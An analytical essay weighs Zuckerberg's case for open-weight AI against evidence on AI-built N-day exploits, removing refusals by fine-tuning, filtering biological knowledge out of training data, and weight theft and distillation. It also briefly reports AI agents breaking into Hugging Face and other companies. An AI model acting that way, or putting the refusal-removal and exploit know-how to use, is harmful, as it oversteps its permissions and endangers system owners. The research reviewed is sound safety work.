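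None of these figures measures exactly the head start in the worked example. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes three periods: the gap between release dates, the time particular people take to find an adequate substitute, and the time they take to carry out an attack or put a defence in place. A criminal group may take months to make good use of a new open model, but it may also have gained access to a closed one earlier through a stolen account. Defenders face delays too, such as legal review and purchasing.

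The Llama models of 2023 were weaker than the best closed ones, so defenders who bought access to a closed model had a head start over anyone who relied on Llama. They had it because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, unlike Meta, kept their best models closed. According to TIME, Meta claimed in July 2024 that its largest new Llama was the first open model to reach the frontier. If that was right, buyers of closed models no longer had much of a head start over people who downloaded Llama, and they would have had none if every leading company had followed Zuckerberg's advice.

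### Between the patch and the attack

Publishing a security fix can help attackers. They can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw, then attack everyone who has not yet updated. Security people call such a flaw an N-day, after the number of days since its disclosure.

This work used to be slow, so computer owners who updated within a few weeks were usually safe. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, note that the 2017 WannaCry attack on Windows computers came 59 days after Microsoft published the fix. They also cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, which found that attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 such flaws.

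Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested how much of that time AI removes. They gave several Claude models 18 recent security repairs for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, along with the program before and after each repair. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model, crashed the unrepaired version using 14 of the 18 flaws. For eight of them, it also wrote a working exploit, an attack program that ran code of the attacker's choosing. The first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. Firefox's repairs typically appeared in its public source code 19 days before they reached users through a normal update, so anyone could study them in the meantime.

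Windows patches are harder to turn into attacks because Microsoft does not publish the source code, but Mythos Preview turned 8 of 21 into attacks that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. Xiao and colleagues note that Microsoft's automatic update service for organisations typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled devices and 11 days to force a restart.

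The test conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers had switched off the model's safeguards, and they tested Firefox's JavaScript engine without the full browser's further layers of protection. Real attackers also have to find targets, deliver the attack and avoid detection. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the conclusion that powerful models are dangerous in the wrong hands, since it sells controlled access to them.

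The evidence no longer comes only from Anthropic or only from closed models. A report summarised by Epoch AI on 29 October 2026 found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet shipped into working one-click attacks, for six releases of the browser and at roughly $1,000 each. Epoch AI had just estimated that the model was half a year behind the best closed models. This kind of attack therefore doesn't require the best AI or much computing power, so a defender with a better model and a hundred times the computing power gains little until the update is installed on users' machines.

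This is the most serious problem for the version of the argument in the 2024 letter. Zuckerberg was probably right that large institutions would outspend small attackers on AI, but he assumed that spending would decide the outcome. Once a fix is public, the outcome depends mainly on how quickly people install it. Zuckerberg said the world can upgrade "pretty quickly", but an attacker can need a day or less to exploit the flaw.

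### Early access for defenders

The main alternative to open release is to give defenders the strongest models first and keep them from everyone else for as long as possible. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that both companies require organisations to register before using the models best at exploiting security flaws.

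Firefox shows what a capable defender can do with such access. In 2025 Mozilla typically fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, found 22 in February 2026, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. In April, with Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423. Mythos Preview accounted for 271 of the fixes in a single version of the browser, and Mozilla rated 180 of those flaws high-severity. One of the flaws Mozilla disclosed had been in the code for 20 years.

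Mozilla's developers had long accepted that they could make attacks expensive but could not eliminate the flaws behind them. But in *The zero-days are numbered* they wrote that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." A program contains a limited number of flaws, and attackers cannot use the ones its developers have fixed. If defenders find nearly all the flaws first, better AI eventually stops helping attackers. Zuckerberg could use this argument unchanged, except that Mozilla did the work with a model attackers could not download.

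More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and Mozilla had to build its own system to check, sort and track what the AI found. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) treats the capacity to repair flaws as the main limit on defenders. Open-weight models can ease this limit somewhat, for instance by drafting repairs or examining private code that a company may not send to an outside service. But running them takes money and staff time, and a cheap model that reports many false flaws can leave the people who check its reports with more work than before.

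Early access also works only if the developer chooses the right defenders and they finish their work before a comparable open model appears. Mozilla was an obvious choice because it has experienced staff and a browser that updates itself. The operator of an old water-treatment plant is less likely to get an invitation and less able to use one. In July 2026 the White House announced a clearinghouse that may help with this. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* describes it as a way to verify flaws found with AI and report them to the people who defend government systems and critical infrastructure, who would then benefit without having the model themselves.

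In September 2026, a blogger called jyn wrote in *a year to fix security* that Glasswing and Daybreak were running out of time, because Z.ai had released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash and anyone could now get cheap models capable of dangerous hacking. In jyn's view, AI could find and fix the flaws quickly enough, and deploying the fixes would be the hard part. This is a personal blog, but it agrees with the patching data.

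Z.ai took a middle course with GLM-5.3. According to Axios, it held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model, and said it would strengthen the safety controls in the meantime. Those controls will not restrain people who remove them after downloading the weights. The partners got a small head start. In the worked example, more than 7,000 of the 10,000 machines are still vulnerable after 14 days, even if their owners patch quickly.

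Open release lets defenders use a model without asking permission, an advantage no access programme can match. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, in July 2026, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities, told The Next Web that this was overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

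They disagree largely because they have different defenders in mind. Hugging Face has engineers who can put a new model to work during an emergency, so an open model may be more useful to it than a place on a waiting list. Most hospitals have nobody who could do that. They depend on their suppliers to find flaws early and on their own staff to install the repairs, so a public release helps them only if it speeds up either of those steps more than it speeds up the attackers.

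Meta has since moved some way from the position in Zuckerberg's letter. In August 2026 it released Glimmer, a new series of open models. Meta trained them by distillation, using the outputs of Muse Spark, a larger model that it keeps closed (Fortune, *Meta brandishes open source AI models again*, 2026). Meta's security staff can therefore use a stronger model than the ones attackers can download from the company. Fortune links the renewed interest in open models to competition with OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers, not to any plan to give defenders a head start.

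## Biological weapons and the limits of the defence argument

Zuckerberg drew on computer security for his claim that stronger AI protects people from weaker AI, and Patel doubted that the claim would hold for biological weapons. They discussed this for about six minutes of the April 2024 interview. Patel was not hostile to open release and said he would be disappointed by a future in which ordinary people had no access to AI. But he wanted to know what would protect the public once a model's weights were released.

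The interviewer said that models at the time were like a Google search and far from dangerous, but he imagined a later one that was more like chatting with a biology researcher. Someone could show it a Petri dish, and it would explain why their smallpox sample had not grown and what to change. Meta could train such a model to refuse, he said, but anyone with the weights could train the refusal away. Zuckerberg replied, "That's true," and added that he did think it was an issue. He then turned to the danger of one institution having far stronger AI than everyone else, and to his thought experiment about a hacker from the future.

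Patel asked how open AI would stop someone from causing mayhem, for example with a bioweapon, and suggested that the rest of the world might develop vaccines very fast. Zuckerberg answered only about computer security, so Patel returned to bioweapons and asked how anyone knew that they worked the same way.

Zuckerberg said he didn't know that the defence argument applied to every threat, and that it made sense for the people most worried about AI to focus on bioweapons. He said developers can "try to not train certain knowledge into the model", and that other AI systems can understand the threat and balance the person behind it. Without such systems, he said, a sufficiently bad actor "could be a risk". Patel, the interviewer, then moved on to deceptive models, so Zuckerberg never explained what the balancing AI would do.

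A few minutes earlier, Patel had asked what Meta would have to see in a model to keep it closed. Zuckerberg replied that whether Meta could mitigate a model's bad behaviour mattered more than what the behaviour was. By that standard, Meta should keep Patel's hypothetical smallpox-advising model closed unless one of Zuckerberg's two answers works, because Zuckerberg had just agreed that people could remove the usual mitigation.

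### Why a vaccine is slower than a patch

The idea of a balancing AI has the same problem as the computer security argument, only worse. A software repair can reach millions of machines in days, but someone has to test a vaccine, manufacture it, deliver it and persuade people to take it. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, raised this objection to Zuckerberg's letter, telling TIME that a virus can kill within days while a treatment may take years to deploy.

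Covid-19 shows that little of the delay in producing a vaccine comes from a lack of intelligence. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020 and Moderna designed its vaccine within days, but Western regulators didn't authorise the first vaccines until that December. Testing and manufacturing took up most of the time in between, and a cleverer AI model would have shortened those stages much less than the design stage.

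Speed still matters a lot, because an outbreak grows while defenders work. In a hypothetical outbreak that starts with ten people and doubles every five days, there are about 10,000 infections after 50 days and about 10 million after 100. An AI that cut the response time from 100 days to 50 would prevent nearly all of those 10 million infections. This is the strongest argument for Zuckerberg's answer, but it assumes that AI can speed up the slow stages too.

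The defenders' head start also helps less in biology. Mozilla could use a strong model to repair Firefox before anyone attacked it, but vaccine makers usually need to know which pathogen they are fighting. Governments can prepare more general defences, such as better ventilation, stocks of masks, early detection of new diseases and checks on who orders synthetic DNA. Zuckerberg would have answered Patel better by citing these measures. They work whichever model the attacker has, but publishing a model's weights does not put them in place, which takes years and public money.

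"Will succeed less" is a weak reassurance when a single success could be catastrophic. A bank can survive some break-ins and restore its files from backups, but one successful biological attack could start a pandemic even if 99 other attempts failed.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Zuckerberg's suggestion about training has held up better. A model that refuses to discuss a subject usually still contains the information, so an attacker only has to remove the refusal. If the developer filters the subject out of the training data, the attacker has to train the model on it, which requires more computing power and, more importantly, the right material.

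O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch. The team came mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. They used one of Meta's open models, Llama 3.3 70B, to list terms from biology papers related to biological threats. Their stricter filter discarded every training document that contained at least two of the terms, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage and 9% in a shorter final stage. A milder version passed flagged documents from the final stage to a second program, which checked them in context and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

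The researchers measured the result with exam questions about proxy knowledge, meaning fairly harmless facts that someone who understood biological threats would probably know. The standard test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on questions with four options. On a harder version that corrected for such tricks, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model in other subjects.

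The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models further on about 300 million tokens (words and pieces of words) of relevant scientific text, in 10,000 steps. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the filtered models withstood this more than ten times better than models that had received their safeguards after training. Ordinary retraining on Wikipedia articles undid the best of those later safeguards but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

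This is impressive, though 10,000 steps is not much. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and renting them for that long probably costs a few hundred dollars at most. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more. They expect good training material to be the bottleneck, because the test and the collection of papers they borrowed cost more than $200,000 to make. They think truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble, but nobody has measured how much harder.

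Supplying the information later does defeat filtering. A filtered model given a paper's abstract could answer questions about it nearly as well as an unfiltered one. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's internal processing of the subject helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find such documents could read them without any AI. That is true of looking up a fact, but Patel was worried about a model that could explain what had gone wrong in someone's experiment, which a paper can't do.

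Later experiments made filtering stronger. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because the models they could train were too small to have dangerous abilities anyway. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the equivalent unfiltered model used about one thirtieth of the computing power.

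Rathi and Radford found that restoring medical knowledge to a model trained on filtered data took 13 times as much text as restoring it after a leading method had been used to make a finished model forget it. However, larger models needed less retraining relative to their original training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also pushed medical knowledge out of the model while it trained on filtered data. At 1 billion weights, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model as with filtering alone.

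All of these models are far smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, and companies that filter their full-sized models have published little about it. O'Brien and colleagues list Meta among several developers that have mentioned filtering harmful material, but none gave precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. Partial filtering may achieve little. When OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss, it filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved several sets of biology data. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with a similar OpenAI model whose biology data had not been halved, and found no substantial difference on biology tests.

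The evidence is weaker still for models that learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of text. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that attackers may be able to recover what developers filtered out. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the good results from language models carry over to protein models.

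Filtering also slightly weakened Rathi and Radford's models in general biology, the subject next to the one removed. Zuckerberg's two answers also conflict, because a model without knowledge of dangerous pathogens can't do much for the people defending against them. Defenders would need a second model that has this knowledge, and its developer would have to keep it from the public. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company with a closed model could connect it to a database of sensitive knowledge for trusted users only. The 2026 paper on protein models mentions a training technique that yields two models, one with the dangerous ability for trusted users and one without. These are sensible ideas, but they depend on the kind of restricted access that Zuckerberg was arguing against.

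### The search-engine baseline

This effort is worthwhile only if a model gives an attacker something they could not easily get elsewhere. Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. Zuckerberg relied on this idea in his July 2024 letter. He noted that models learn from information already on the internet, and proposed to start by asking whether a model could help people do more harm than a quick Google search could.

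A trial in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025 came close to testing that. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with little or no laboratory experience who had eight weeks in a laboratory to work alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI summaries blocked from their search results.

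Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and did so about six days sooner. They also got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results afterwards and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI may have made no difference or even made success less likely.

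The participants' experience suggests that AI helped modestly. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because much laboratory work is easier to show than to describe. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it grew more convinced it would have helped. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners may have struggled to notice these errors.

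This is good but limited evidence for Zuckerberg's baseline, because so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

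The trial was also limited to beginners. AI may help trained biologists more, because they are better able to spot bad answers and ask more precise questions. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

### Worst-case tests before release

A developer about to publish weights also has to consider skilled attackers, including those who modify the model first. To account for such attackers before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company trained the model to stop refusing requests, gave it web browsing and trained it further on biology tasks. They assumed an attacker with expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

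The altered model improved substantially on many biology tests, partly because it had stopped refusing to answer. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored below o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, and about level with o3 on four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit. OpenAI rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model gives beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that the altered gpt-oss did not reach High either.

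Wallace and colleagues then compared it with open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. On most tests, at least one of these models already came close to the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI was about to release. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a small amount of biological risk. They had not retrained the rival models in the same way, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them, which strengthens their conclusion.

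In his letter, Zuckerberg compared a model with a search engine, whereas OpenAI gave most weight to what earlier AI models could already do. OpenAI's baseline therefore rises with every release. If each new open model is 3% more useful to an attacker than the last, every developer can accurately call its own contribution small, yet after ten releases the total has grown by about a third. Wallace and colleagues saw this danger and wrote that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk. Zuckerberg's comparison is better in this respect, provided that the search engine doesn't include AI answers.

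Meta now publishes its own assessments. It says it tested Muse Spark, its closed model, for chemical and biological threats before and after adding protections. The model card for its smaller open-weight relative, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, puts chemical and biological risk no higher than moderate. For an open-weight model, the results without protections matter more, and the results from a version that testers have deliberately retrained for harm matter most.

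### Does the baseline hold in 2026?

Patel's remark that models were like Google search fairly described what most people could do with them in April 2024, and Zuckerberg's baseline suited that year's Llama models. The baseline began to look doubtful in 2025. O'Brien and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying in May that it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make such weapons. In July, as a precaution, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology.

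Both companies were being cautious and had not shown that their models could do this. Hong and colleagues' participants could use Claude Opus 4, and the AI group still did not complete the core tasks more often than the group without AI. Computer-based tests therefore seem to overstate how much a model helps a beginner in the lab. But the trial used mid-2025 models, and some, including GPT-5, were added only in its second half. Hong and colleagues point to newer systems built for biology that make fewer of the errors that held their participants back, and they expect people to get better at using AI.

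Open-weight models have been catching up. If they trail the best closed models by four to eight months, as estimates of general ability suggest, the public could download a model comparable to the closed models of mid-2025 by the spring of 2026. Its knowledge of biology might be weaker if the developer had filtered the training data thoroughly. There seems to be no laboratory trial of 2026 models like the one in Massachusetts, so nobody can say with confidence that they help little more than a search engine does. A developer can no longer take Zuckerberg's baseline for granted before publishing a leading model's weights, and would need to test the model against it, with the safeguards removed and with people who know some biology.

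## Why he thought secrecy would fail against China

A developer who decides that a model is too dangerous to publish still has to stop people from stealing it. Zuckerberg doubted that American companies could stop China from stealing theirs. If he was right, keeping models closed would deny them to students and small firms but not to the Chinese government, the foreign government that worries Washington most.

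### Where he made the argument

Zuckerberg made this argument most clearly in his letter of 23 July 2024, rather than in an interview. Slashdot's *Open Source AI Better for US as China Will Steal Tech Anyway* (2024) reproduced the passage. He wrote that America's adversaries are "great at espionage", that stealing models that "fit on a thumb drive" is relatively easy, and that most technology companies are far from making it harder. If all models were closed, he expected a few big companies and hostile governments to have the best ones, while start-ups, universities and small businesses missed out. He added that confining American companies to closed development made it more likely that the US would not lead at all.

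The letter also had a political purpose. TIME noted that bills in California and Washington would have limited which systems companies like Meta could release. Fear of helping China was an obvious reason to vote for such limits, and Zuckerberg needed an answer to it.

Zuckerberg hadn't answered the objection about China when it came up three months earlier, in April 2024. Near the end of their discussion of open source, Patel said there was a case for not publishing a model's design, because China could use it to catch up and then win a race to much stronger AI. Zuckerberg answered, "Yeah," and Patel moved on to the metaverse. Patel had been summing up more than asking a question, and had ended by saying that it seemed reasonable to keep one's options open. Zuckerberg was probably agreeing with that last point.

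In July, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him about China in an interview released with Llama 3.1. The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg opposes locking China down on AI technology* (2024) quotes him as calling the idea of locking everything down "really wrong". His reason was that the US thrives on open and decentralised innovation. He thought a five- or ten-year lead over China was not a reasonable goal, and proposed a perpetual lead of six or eight months. In the translated and rearranged version in ChainCatcher's *Zuckerberg's In-Depth Interview* (2024), he also wanted leading companies to work with the US government to keep the country ahead.

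The newsletter writer Rowan Cheung interviewed Zuckerberg for the same launch. The video, *Mark Zuckerberg on Llama 3.1, Open Source, AI Agents, Safety, and more* (2024), has a chapter of just over two minutes on open source and global competition. Zuckerberg may have made the espionage argument there, but it is not among the excerpts in Cheung's *Exclusive interview with Mark Zuckerberg* (2024).

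Zuckerberg was certainly making this argument aloud by January 2025, when he told Joe Rogan he was sceptical that anyone could lock AI down. If companies tried, he said, the only ones with access would be the big companies and "the Chinese government that steals it from them" (Speak's *#2255*, a machine transcript, at about two hours and 19 minutes). He accepted that adversaries might also get hold of open models, and said the way to defend against them was to build AI into many different systems, which repeats his argument about computer security. Rogan agreed at once that it was far too late to contain the technology, so he didn't question the claim about theft.

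### How well companies guard their weights

The thumb drive claim is hardly an exaggeration. At two bytes each, the 405 billion weights of the largest Llama 3.1 model take up 810 gigabytes, and shops sell thumb drives that hold more. The hard part for a thief is copying the file onto the drive or sending it out through the company's network.

The large size of the weights file helps the company protect it. If engineers cap outgoing traffic at one megabyte a second on the machines that store the weights, copying 810 gigabytes takes more than nine days, which gives security staff time to notice. Anthropic adopted limits of this kind in May 2025 and gave the same reason in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*. A training method is much harder to guard because an employee can remember it and take that knowledge elsewhere.

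Two months before Zuckerberg's letter, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND published a detailed study of the problem, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It describes 38 ways of stealing weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribing staff, and defines five security levels by the strongest attacker a company could probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers the company could probably stop |
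|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest employees |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by those agencies |

Nevo and colleagues describe the top of this scale as an attack by about a thousand experts working for years on a budget of up to a billion dollars. They thought companies could not yet defend themselves against that, and would need years of work and help from national security agencies to do so. Much of their advice for the lower levels is ordinary good practice, such as keeping weights on a few closely watched systems, letting fewer employees access them and paying outsiders to try to break in.

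Zuckerberg was therefore probably right that China could have taken an American company's weights in 2024 if it wanted them badly enough. Public cases from those years also support his low opinion of the industry's security. The *New York Times* reported in July 2024 (*A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets*) that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, and its executives believed the hacker was a private individual.

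Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, needed very little equipment to take confidential material about the company's AI chips and data centres. Starting in 2022, he copied it into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google found out more than a year after he began. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice.

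Neither of them took a model's weights, but weights have leaked. Llama's did in 2023, and in January 2024 an older model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access. Both companies had given their weights to outsiders before the leaks, which is different from having them stolen by spies.

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a government stealing the weights of a leading closed model. The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no theft has happened, since the thief would keep quiet and the victim might not know. But Zuckerberg wrote as though theft were close to certain, which the public record doesn't establish.

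Security has improved since then, though not enough to refute him. The protections Anthropic introduced in 2025 included more than a hundred controls, some of which required a second person's approval before anyone could access the weights. Anthropic designed them to stop criminals and other non-state attackers and did not claim they would stop a government that singled the company out. In August, Fortune (2026) noted that AI models, including Meta's, had hacked other companies at least three times. Those incidents were not thefts of weights, and a company may guard its weights more closely than its test systems. Still, they cast doubt on how firmly the industry controls what leaves its networks.

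### Theft compared with publication

Andrea Miotti of Control AI told TIME in reply to the letter that Zuckerberg admits hostile actors can easily steal advanced AI, "but his solution is to just give it to them for free." This is a little unfair, because Zuckerberg argued that secrecy hurts everyone else and brings no benefit. But Miotti does identify the weak step in the argument. Even if China can steal a model, it still matters when China gets it, how sure China can be of getting it, and who else gets it.

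Suppose a company's security is so poor that thieves have a 10% chance of stealing its model weights in any month. If *p* is the monthly chance of theft, the chance that the weights are still safe after *n* months is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which here is 53% after six months and 28% after a year. Over the first year, the company keeps the weights to itself for just under seven months on average. If the monthly chance is 50%, the average falls to about six weeks. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a company can fail to protect its weights most of the time and still gain a useful delay that it would lose by publishing them on the first day.

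Zuckerberg valued delays of about this length. He told Bloomberg that a six- or eight-month lead would be "a very big advantage". That is consistent with his support for open release if he meant a lead in developing models rather than in having access to them. American companies would publish one model while training the next, so China would always have the older one. This works as long as Chinese developers don't build on the models they download.

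Patel had asked him nearly the same thing in April 2024, when he asked whether a country with a lot of computing power, such as Kuwait or the United Arab Emirates, could take Llama 4 and make something much smarter. Zuckerberg thought there would be "dynamics like that" and said companies around the world had already built new models from the design of Llama 2 70B. He expected the design to limit such gains until somebody released a better one. By his account, then, each release gives other countries a jump in ability that they can extend for a while. A government with far more computing power than a start-up could presumably extend it further.

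In a passage of his letter that M. G. Siegler quoted on his site, Zuckerberg also wrote that he expected AI development to stay very competitive, so opening one model would not give away "a massive advantage over the next best models". This is a good answer to shareholders who ask why Meta gives away something so expensive, because OpenAI or Google would have had a comparable model anyway. It is less reassuring about China, because the next best models in July 2024 were mostly American and closed.

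Stolen models also reach fewer people than published ones. A Slashdot reader pointed out that publishing powerful models gives them to China's whole software industry, while stolen ones are probably harder to get and to turn into products. An intelligence agency that stole an American model would have good reason to share it with only a few people, because a thousand companies using it would reveal the theft. It would also have to steal each new version. With Llama, anyone in China could download each new release along with instructions for running it, and some of the people who adapted an early version had links to the Chinese military.

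Publishing model weights also helps governments other than China's. Few of them could mount a theft at the top of RAND's scale, but all of them can download a published model. Chaudhry, of the Future of Life Institute, told TIME that the most authoritarian states would probably repurpose models like Llama to hold on to power. Most of those states would have no strong model to run in private unless someone published one. They would still need chips to run it, which limits what a poor government can do with a very large model.

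Keeping models closed hurts the groups Zuckerberg worried about less than his letter implies. A start-up can pay to use a closed model, though it has less control than it would over a downloaded one. A university can't study the weights unless the company gives its researchers special access. The letter sensibly recommended that leading companies work closely with the American government and its allies so that they could make the best use of new advances, but companies can do this without publishing their models.

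The companies can also improve their security. Zuckerberg described poor security as almost impossible to change, but he runs one of the companies, and Meta could have set out to reach RAND's third or fourth security level, as its rivals were starting to do. A second Slashdot reader called his view defeatist and wanted the US to get better at counter-espionage. Someone replied that this was not Zuckerberg's job. It is partly his job, because a government agency can warn a company about spies but can't decide which of its engineers may copy the weights.

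Requiring approval to touch a model slows engineers down, and companies competing to release first will be tempted to cut corners. If companies had to protect their models completely from a top-priority Chinese operation, Zuckerberg would be right that they couldn't. But they could aim to make theft slow and uncertain and to keep out everyone except the best state agencies, and his argument is no reason to abandon that more modest aim.

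### Copying a model without stealing it

Besides spying, a developer can gain a closed model's abilities through distillation, which may be the more important route. The developer asks a strong model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. It only has to pass for a customer and never sees the weights, so the protections in RAND's study do little to prevent this.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, doing this with its models. DeepSeek's researchers later denied that their reasoning model had learned by copying OpenAI's examples, but acknowledged that web pages in its training data contained text from other AI systems. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic made a more detailed accusation that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent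 accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these and DeepSeek for about 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within a day.

These are Anthropic's claims about its competitors, and it benefits if Washington sees them as thieves. If the claims are broadly right, they partly support Zuckerberg, because they show that competitors can copy a closed model's abilities through its ordinary service, starting within a day of release. But they also weaken his view that espionage is easy. Companies that already had Claude's weights would have had little reason to open thousands of false accounts to question it. Chinese intelligence might have had the weights without sharing them, but then the theft would have done little for China's AI industry.

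Distillation is also easier with an open-weight model. A closed provider can spot suspicious traffic, close accounts and withhold the intermediate details that make the best training material. Someone with the weights can query the model as much as their computers allow, and can record the probability it assigned to every possible next word, not just the word it produced. Zuckerberg promoted this use in July 2024, when he told Cheung he was most excited about people using Llama 3.1 to distil and fine-tune their own models.

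### What Chinese open-weight models changed

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, ten days after Rogan's interview with Zuckerberg came out. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 did about as well at mathematics and programming as o1, which OpenAI had released in full the month before. DeepSeek published R1's weights under a licence with almost no restrictions. It also published six smaller models trained on R1's answers, two built on Llama and four on Alibaba's models. DeepSeek had evidently found Llama useful, but it had trained R1 from its own base model.

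Zuckerberg had told Rogan that if America kept its AI closed, the best AI would be left to big companies and the Chinese government. Ten days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek was giving away a model close to the best American ones. In April 2025, he talked with Patel about DeepSeek, export controls and the values built into Chinese models.

Other Chinese developers followed, and by the summer of 2026 their progress had become a political issue in Washington. The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg says the US should not block Chinese AI models* (2026) reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in mid-July, had intensified a dispute over whether to restrict such models. On 24 July, twenty-five organisations signed a letter in favour of open weights. Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Elon Musk took that side, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued for tighter controls on the most capable systems. Zuckerberg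 told the Financial Times that a ban on Chinese models was "not an effective solution" and that the US should find out where it was behind and fix that. Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that he repeated this in a 6,500-word essay in August. He wanted American open models to be the best in the world and asked the government to remove obstacles to building them.

China's success weakens the espionage argument because Chinese developers now have less to gain from stealing American models. If a theft takes six months, Moonshot AI or Z.ai may already have published a model as good as the stolen one. Theft is still worthwhile when an American model is well ahead of the published Chinese ones, particularly if it has unusual abilities in hacking or biology. But it is no longer safe to assume that China's access to strong AI depends on what American companies publish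 or fail to protect.

Zuckerberg predicted that start-ups and universities would go without the leading models if American companies kept theirs closed. Chinese open-weight models have removed much of that harm. In 2026 most of the best American models are closed, but a start-up that wants weights can download a Chinese model that is a few months behind them, though not an American one of the same quality.

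The case for keeping models closed has weakened just as much. When Meta released the largest Llama 3.1, it claimed to have the first open model at the frontier, so its decision affected what anyone in the world could download. If Meta had withheld a mid-level model in 2026, a criminal or a foreign army would have used a Chinese one instead. Keeping American models closed now protects only the capabilities that the best open Chinese models still lack, and only until those models catch up.

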